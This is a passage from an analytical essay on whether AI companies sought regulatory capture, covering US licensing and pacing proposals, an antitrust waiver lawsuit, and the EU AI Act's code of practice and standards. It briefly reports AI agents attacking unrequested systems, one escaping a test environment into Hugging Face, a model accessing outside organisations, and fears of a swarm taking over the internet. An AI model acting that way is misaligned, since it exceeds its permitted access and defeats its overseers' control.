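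The reversal gives reason to doubt that Altman meant what he said in 2023, but it also weakens the theory that OpenAI wanted licensing to keep competitors out. OpenAI had more reason to want such a barrier in 2025, when it faced more rivals, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap open model had alarmed American investors that January. By then, however, the new administration and the Republican committee chairs disliked licensing. Altman may have been asking for whatever he thought the senators he was addressing would accept.

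### Sacks accuses Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture in AI policy came in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears about AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups. Anthropic had recently backed SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to disclose their safety practices.

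Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He said that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The point about revenue is a good answer to the charge that this particular law hurt start-ups. The point about customers is weaker, because most start-ups that use AI build products on somebody else's model. A rule that stopped a few others from training their own models would leave Anthropic's customers in business, though perhaps paying higher prices. Sacks came from an industry that owns shares in start-ups, and he offered no evidence about what Anthropic intended.

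### From testing to pacing

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much more than disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private body authorised by the government. The government could then block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, and Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism in how this power was used. This is close to what Altman had asked for in 2023, though Amodei did not call it a licence.

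Anthropic had also seen what officials could do without a testing law. Hadas Gold reports in *'It feels like early COVID'* that the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable, because officials feared that users could get around their safeguards. Anthropic called the action overblown, and the models eventually came out as planned. A company in that position may want a testing law to protect it from the government as much as from its competitors.

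Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

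1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

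The second step might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Section 1 forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly might be one. Amodei therefore wanted the government to mediate, and thought some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

OpenAI was less cautious. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman said two days later that the company would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. More than 1,300 staff at major technology companies signed an open letter asking the government for tools to help slow AI development. According to Hadas Gold, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI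 supported the letter.

The request for a waiver had reached Congress by then. Ashley Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported an attempt to add one to the annual defence bill. Press reports linked the attempt to Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. It is less clear how broad a waiver the companies wanted. Amodei had written of a narrow waiver for certain conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

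On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking triple damages and an injunction. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. As Stan explains, they rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They present Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance, and treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

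On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five elements for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier in general. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

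### The case against the developers

Critics on the left and the right think a slowdown would suit the companies asking for it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that an endless race to spend billions on bigger models may not appeal to investors. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) accepts that the proposal may be sincere, but argues that the extra time would still give the leading developers a strategic benefit.

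Amodei's own text supports this argument. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Developers could reasonably want this if competition keeps them from being careful, but members of a cartel would want it too, since each would gladly spend less on improving its product if it knew the others would do the same.

When a cartel of leaders slows down, though, outsiders catch up. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson in The Alpena News, puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders halved their pace and the followers did not, that lead would be gone in eight months, because the leaders would make only four months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. A slowdown is therefore a poor way to shut out competitors unless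 the government also holds them back.

The critics' case is most persuasive when it considers Anthropic's requests together. An antitrust waiver would let the leading developers slow down, and a federal approval process would stop others from overtaking them while they did. Erickson makes most of this argument. He expects Anthropic to pass any approval process based on model size and start-ups to fail it, and says the gap between open and closed models will close on its own "unless Washington keeps it open".

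The June proposal creates a further problem for open models, because Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block it. Anthropic can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but a developer cannot recall weights it has published. A regulator that insisted on reversibility would in effect ban open frontier models, however cheap its tests were. But if a model is dangerous, the inability to recall it is also a reason for caution.

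Erickson also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. He traces money from Anthropic's early investors to groups that campaign for AI regulation, and expects the new agency's advisers to come from non-profits that the same donors fund. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said in September that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". These connections would matter a great deal in choosing an evaluator, but they are poor evidence that the campaigners are working for Anthropic's profits. Donors who fear AI might well fund both a company that promises to be careful and groups that want to regulate it.

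In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called alliances of this kind "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal distillers and preachers who both gained when American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists supply the moral argument, while the bootleggers supply the money. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, with people who fear catastrophe as the Baptists and the established companies as the bootleggers. Even if everyone who warns of catastrophe is sincere, the companies may end up writing the details of the rules.

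Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is too kind a word because it suggests that the rules once belonged to somebody else, when big business created them. This objection doesn't affect the three-part test, which doesn't depend on when the influence began. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for denying that AI needs regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf, in a 2025 paper in *AI and Society*, warns that AI safety regulation is vulnerable to capture. Even people who accept the safety case therefore have a reason to examine closely who would run the system.

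### A fixed cost and a threshold

Erickson argues on economic grounds that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can easily absorb but a start-up cannot. Suppose that testing and auditing cost $20 million a year for a developer of any size. An established developer has revenue of $10 billion. A small one has revenue of $50 million and trains only modest models. A challenger has the same revenue as the small developer but has raised $1 billion from investors to train a frontier model. A rule requiring this testing and auditing could apply to all developers, to companies with revenue above $500 million, or to models above a compute threshold that only frontier models reach.

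| Developer | Rule for everyone | Revenue threshold | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, revenue $10 billion | $20 million (0.2% of revenue) | $20 million (0.2%) | $20 million (0.2%) |
| Small, revenue $50 million | $20 million (40%) | nothing | nothing |
| Challenger, revenue $50 million | $20 million (40%) | nothing | $20 million (40%) |

Without a threshold, the rule would probably put the small developer out of business, and Erickson would be right. With either a revenue or a compute threshold, the small developer would pay nothing, and the choice between them matters only to the challenger, the company an established developer has most reason to fear. SB 53 uses a revenue threshold for its main duties, while Amodei's June proposal uses compute. There is a good safety reason to use compute, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its developer has few customers.

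Even then, $20 million is only 2 per cent of the billion dollars that the challenger has raised, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford an audit. Waiting for approval could hurt it much more. If it spends $50 million a month, a three-month wait costs $150 million, and it may have nothing else to sell in the meantime, while the established developer keeps selling last year's model. So whether a testing law keeps out competitors depends less on the price of the tests than on how long they take and how much discretion the regulator has.

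### What the developers can say in reply

Size thresholds, which the developers have consistently proposed, are their best answer to the charge that they want to crush start-ups. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Amodei often asks for lighter burdens on small companies that are not at the frontier. Altman said much the same in 2023. But a size threshold would not exempt Meta or a well-funded challenger.

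The proposers would also make sacrifices. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators before any law required it, and has since begun working with them. It delayed its next model without waiting for its competitors, which is hard to explain if all it wanted was a cartel. These are real sacrifices, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large they are. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market debut. Anthropic announced the training delay eleven days after that debut. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of METR's evaluators with bank supervisors, because the supervisors have the threat of serious government penalties behind them.

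One of Erickson's complaints is now much weaker. He pointed out in September that Amodei's essay left out product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more than audits would. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's position in November that regulation should not weaken existing liability, that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. A company seeking a weak federal rule to protect itself would have asked for the opposite on all three.

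Many people with no AI company to protect want similar rules. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, most of them academics, wrote in *Science* in 2024 that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports a similar reading of the November 2026 midterm elections, that voters were unhappy about AI.

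Scientists and voters can be wrong, but their support makes it harder to call a testing law contrary to the public interest just because Anthropic asked for it. That support doesn't extend to the antitrust waiver, which Gallup didn't ask about. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves the companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

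If those lawyers are right, the companies could share safety research and test results without a waiver, and would need one mainly to agree on a pace of development. That agreement is the part of the plan that most resembles a cartel, though it would also do the most to stop a race if Amodei is right about the danger. The waiver therefore deserves more suspicion than the testing law, and a pace set by a public body would be easier to defend than a private agreement among the companies.

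### No licence and no waiver

By early December 2026 the developers had obtained neither a federal licensing law nor an antitrust waiver. Hadas Gold found that Congress had debated AI regulation but passed no overall law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House of Representatives, and on 30 November Stanton still described federal legislation as largely stalled. The government's programme for reviewing new models before release was voluntary. The export controls on Anthropic's models, which the company had opposed, were a temporary block and created no general duty to get permission.

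According to the subscribers' complaint, Congress had enacted no antitrust exemption and no agency had ordered the companies to coordinate. Officials showed little sign of changing this. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption.

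Under the three-part test, therefore, neither request was capture. The testimony and essays prove that the industry sought a change in policy, but there was no new policy that could have departed from the public interest or been caused by the industry's influence. If the subscribers win their case, they will have proved an unlawful agreement among companies, which is a different wrong and does not require a captured official.

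The industry was divided over licensing, so the refusals don't show that the government is immune to industry influence. Investors and developers of open models opposed licensing, and they got the outcome they wanted. Whether their lobbying caused it is a separate question, and a claim that it did would be a charge of corrosive capture.

The companies did get one agreement from the White House, an accord on "Super Intelligence" that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord created no binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence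 Accord*.

The accord binds nobody, so it cannot keep competitors out and does not support the classic theory of capture. It could be corrosive capture if the companies had used it to head off a binding law. But Amodei asked for binding rules both before and after the accord, while Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. On the public evidence, the accord's weakness looks more like Trump's preference than Anthropic's, though the other signatories may have wanted it weak. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into regulation. If it did, the companies would have a binding rule to influence, including its threshold, its treatment of open models and the choice of evaluators.

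## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and the code of practice

The European Union passed a law covering frontier models while Congress was still debating a federal one. The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include every frontier model. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments then had to agree on a text. Companies lobbied at each stage, and journalists and campaigners have obtained enough of the companies' documents to compare what they asked for with what they got.

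The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. It reserved the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. By 2022 lawmakers were considering whether to treat a general-purpose system as high-risk simply because a customer might put it to a high-risk use.

### OpenAI's requests in 2022

OpenAI opposed the idea. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on the Commission's record of a June 2022 meeting with three OpenAI employees and a seven-page paper the company sent that September, both obtained through freedom of information requests. OpenAI sent the paper eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing. OpenAI argued in the paper that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company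 wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for modest uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check, and the ability to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

The text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 contained much of what OpenAI had sought. It no longer classed general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, omitted the amendment OpenAI had opposed, and included an exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But Parliament had also added a shorter list of duties for powerful "foundation models", including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training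 material, and it wanted independent experts to help evaluate the models. OpenAI said it supported the separate category.

It is hard to say how much of this was OpenAI's doing. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the burden should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, not on those that build general-purpose systems. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, found that Big Tech lobbyists had tried to keep general-purpose systems out of the Act altogether. The Commission had also chosen in 2021 to regulate uses, before its officials first met OpenAI. OpenAI's paper may mostly have supplied arguments for a position that many officials already held.

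### Self-regulation in 2023

In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without penalties. Mistral, a French developer founded that spring, had lobbied for the Act to cover applications of AI but not the underlying models. One of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The German developer Aleph Alpha took a similar position.

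The three governments lost on the main point when negotiators agreed on binding duties that December, after a 36-hour session. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The Act presumes a systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that very few models had then reached. President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

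The duties were still weaker than some lawmakers had wanted. Parliament's text had called for evaluations to involve independent experts, but the Act lets developers do the testing themselves. Developers of open models, which were Mistral's speciality, were exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models posed a systemic risk. The negotiators left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

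Only the second question in the three-part test is easy to answer, since the companies plainly sought weaker duties. The Act's stated aim is a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Dropping the independent experts in Parliament's text was a step away from that aim. But the Act was still closer to it than the 2021 proposal had been, despite what Google, Microsoft and Mistral had wanted. It is also not obvious that lawmakers should have treated every general-purpose system as high-risk. That would have put heavy duties on a chatbot's provider because a few customers might use it to reject job applicants.

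The evidence on causation is also weak. France wanted a national AI champion and would have had reason to protect Mistral even without lobbying. To establish causation, someone would have to show that Mistral changed the government's mind, or that the three governments' paper caused the particular concessions in the final text. Companies very probably influenced the Act, but the evidence does not establish capture.

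### How the code was drafted

The Act's duties are general. It requires developers to assess systemic risks but doesn't specify how often, by what method or with whose help. The code of practice supplies these details. Companies that follow it can expect a "reduced administrative burden", according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But signing doesn't prove compliance, because the code gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

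Drafting of the code began in September 2024 under the AI Office, a new unit of the Commission. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the code and that some 1,000 participants could comment. The experts chaired four working groups and produced drafts in November, December and March before the final version of July 2025. They seemed unlikely to favour the industry. Yoshua Bengio, who had called for governments to be ready to license advanced models, chaired one group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and a critic of big technology companies, chaired another.

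Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, and these drew a complaint. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, draws on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. It reports that fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the organisations invited to these workshops. Some 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to sources, never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

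Everyone else took part in crowded online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten, though sources said it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could react with emojis but could not speak or type comments. Campaign groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Many of these groups had one or two people following the whole process, with little notice and short deadlines, and one insider said they felt "drowned out". Wagner described similar exhaustion among public-interest groups in American rule-making.

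The groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups were taking this complaint to the European Ombudsman. One consultancy, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Another belonged to Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the third, a think tank, had all the big technology companies among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties need not amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This gave them a real opportunity to influence the code by leaving things out, but nobody has shown that any summary was slanted.

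The Commission and the AI Office had not answered the investigators' questions before publication. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups were still complaining in June that the Commission had not responded. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain gave the best defence of the workshops. He said they could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. The chairs also needed to know what developers could do in practice.

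Others thought the process favoured the campaigners. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, described the working groups' leaders as members of civil society and called the second draft's rules overly prescriptive. Developers were outnumbered by about ten to one, but a few dozen companies meeting the code's drafters probably had more influence than several hundred organisations responding with emojis.

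### Discrimination, outside testing and copyright

Unequal access matters for the three-part test only if it changed the code. The clearest change was to the list of systemic risks that every signatory must test for and reduce. The first draft included large-scale discrimination. The second kept it but added a weaker category of risks that developers could merely consider. Google and Microsoft then argued in confidential papers to member states that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged in the weaker category. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two companies had used identical wording. The third draft moved discrimination to the weaker category.

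Members of the European Parliament protested, and ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes their request that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reject the code if necessary. The final version requires developers to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also list other possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic. This partly restores discrimination to the code, since developers must consider it but may decide it is not systemic.

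The legal argument for the change was that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a crude old model can discriminate against women applying for jobs just as easily as a new one. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights organisation CDT, called this reading too narrow because the Act's preamble gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of such risks. Both readings are defensible, so it is hard to tell whether the companies pressured the drafters or persuaded them.

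The first draft of the code called for independent experts to test the riskiest models before release, and the final code kept this requirement, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a loophole, because the developer conducts the search. Still, the code goes further than the Act on outside testing and restores some of what Parliament wanted in 2023.

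Companies had also lobbied against outside testing, but an insider at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that their resistance was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The second draft of the code would have required developers to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others, but the third required them only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright became a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

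So the chairs weakened the text most where the companies lobbied hardest, as one would expect if lobbying caused the changes. This pattern is better evidence of influence than the matching wording, which shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated but not that the chairs listened to them. But only one anonymous person ranked the lobbying efforts, and the chairs may have weakened the copyright measures most because those measures had gone furthest beyond the Act, as the companies said they had.

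### Who signed

The companies could also refuse to sign, and they knew that a voluntary code without the main developers would embarrass the Commission. Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative thought the drafters were trying to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". According to Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a few leading American companies received further privileged access late in the process.

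OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code of practice in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the copyright provisions in particular. Both companies remain bound by the Act. Their objections suggest that the final code still required things that some developers didn't want to do.

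The three-part test gives different results for different provisions of the code. The code did not depart from the public interest on outside testing, at least compared with the Act. It probably did on discrimination, if the benchmark is the protection of fundamental rights that the Act promises. The companies' own papers prove that they sought that change.

Lobbying plausibly led the chairs to make the change on discrimination, but this is unproven. The known papers went to member states, which had a say in approving the code, and no note or witness connects the papers to the chairs' decision. Chairs who worried most about catastrophes may have thought discrimination mattered less in a code about the most advanced models. The American government was also pressing Brussels, perhaps with companies' encouragement. Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that European regulation could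 kill the technology. The change on discrimination is the best candidate for capture in the history of these rules so far. If it was capture, it was weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the public is almost certainly better off with the code than without one.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act itself, as part of a "digital omnibus" of changes to several EU laws. The AI amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses, and the new dates were law by August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives them as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. These are delays of sixteen and twelve months. Developers whose systems were already on the market also got four extra months to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated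 content. The amendments also tightened the Act by adding a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter requesting a two-year pause in the duties on both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The US mission to the EU had also pushed for a pause. The duties on general-purpose models nevertheless began on schedule in August 2025. The Commission's proposal would have given the AI Office more power over AI systems that developers build on their own models.

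Frontier developers therefore gained less from the omnibus than companies that sell or use high-risk systems. However, Google and Microsoft had argued in their 2022 lobbying that the heaviest duties belonged with companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, and the omnibus postponed those duties. A job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects in early 2027 will not yet have the protection that was supposed to justify lighter rules for the underlying model.

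There were also practical reasons for a delay. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. All 27 member states should have told the Commission by August 2025 which national office would be the contact point for enforcement, but only eight had done so by March 2026. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, cites reports that the Commission "uncritically adopted" the industry's call to simplify the Act. That is probably too strong a description of the whole omnibus, because some postponement would have been hard to avoid even if no company had asked for one.

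The form of the delay is more suspicious. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin sooner if the standards were ready, with the later dates as a limit. The final law fixes the later dates. This gives companies certainty, which has some value to the public too, but the delay will now last even if its main justification disappears.

On the three-part test, the companies' request is public and undisputed. The omnibus departs from the Act's promise of protection only where it delays rules that authorities could have enforced. Industry influence may have lengthened the delay, but late standards, unprepared governments and the Commission's wider campaign to make Europe more competitive could explain much of it. Corrosive capture is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the delay, but it has not been proven for any of it.

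### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit started with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), a small number to check the work of the world's richest technology companies.

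On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, had found the office very cooperative until then, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models about their security, their monitoring of how people use the models, and the access they give to outside evaluators. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The requests covered two subjects on which companies had resisted the code.

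OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced closer attention. That summer an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes his warning that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked for more in November.

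The Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic by early December, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Draft procedural rules also suggest that it is preparing for enforcement. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

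An agency under the developers' control would be unlikely to do all this. But the AI Office had not fined anyone in its first four months, and it still depends on developers for most of its information. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three research and advocacy groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

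The two investigations may also fail on a point of law. The Act exempts research, and its duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the market. Both break-ins happened during internal testing, and several lawyers told reporters that the Act does not cover such tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

If the lawyers are right, the law has a serious gap that suits developers. OpenAI's 2022 paper, as Perrigo describes it, did not ask for a research exemption. Without evidence that other companies did, the gap looks more like an oversight than capture. Lawmakers in 2023 may have thought of a dangerous model as something a company sells, and not foreseen one that could do damage before its release.

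## Who writes Europe's technical standards for AI

The European Commission chose independent experts to write the code of practice for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the AI Act relies on technical standards instead. Employees of companies that will have to follow these standards help write them.

### How a harmonised standard works

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by setting general goals in law and leaving the technical detail to standards. A law might say, for example, that toys must not poison children. The Commission then asks one of three private organisations, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, to write a harmonised standard that specifies details such as how much lead the paint may contain and how to measure it. If the Commission finds that the standard fits the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.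 A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

A company can ignore the standard and prove compliance in some other way, but few are likely to do so because it is harder. Most providers of high-risk AI systems also assess their own compliance, so the standard becomes their checklist. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

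The AI Act requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "acceptable". Toxicologists can estimate how much lead harms a child, but no engineer can say how many qualified women a hiring program may wrongly reject before the risk becomes unacceptable. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to certify respect for fundamental rights.

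A standards committee can answer such a question or avoid it. Suppose a program recommends 30 per cent of male applicants for interview but 20 per cent of equally qualified women. The program would fail a standard that set a maximum gap of 5 percentage points, but it might pass unchanged under one that required the provider to measure the gap, record it and consider remedies. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee on AI standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standard-setters tend to prefer rules about process, which make it harder to enforce an outcome. The committee makes a political choice in both cases, because a rule about process lets the company decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

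### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and quality management. In 2025 it replaced that request with one that matched the final Act.

Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, which usually charges a membership fee. They draft the standards in five working groups. Each national body also has a "mirror committee", which agrees on a position for the country's delegation to take to JTC 21. The delegations make the strategic decisions. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry and then to a formal vote of the national bodies.

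A company with offices in several countries can therefore join several mirror committees. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had heard people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Consultants don't have to publicly disclose whose interests they represent. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three of the national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, so this didn't give Microsoft three votes, but the role carries a good deal of influence over the discussion.

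Companies also have an advantage before the discussion starts. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, drafting often begins with an open call for contributions, and a company can submit its own internal policy. If the committee builds on that text, the company will find the standard easy to follow. This resembles information capture, except that the company helps write the rule as well as supplying the facts.

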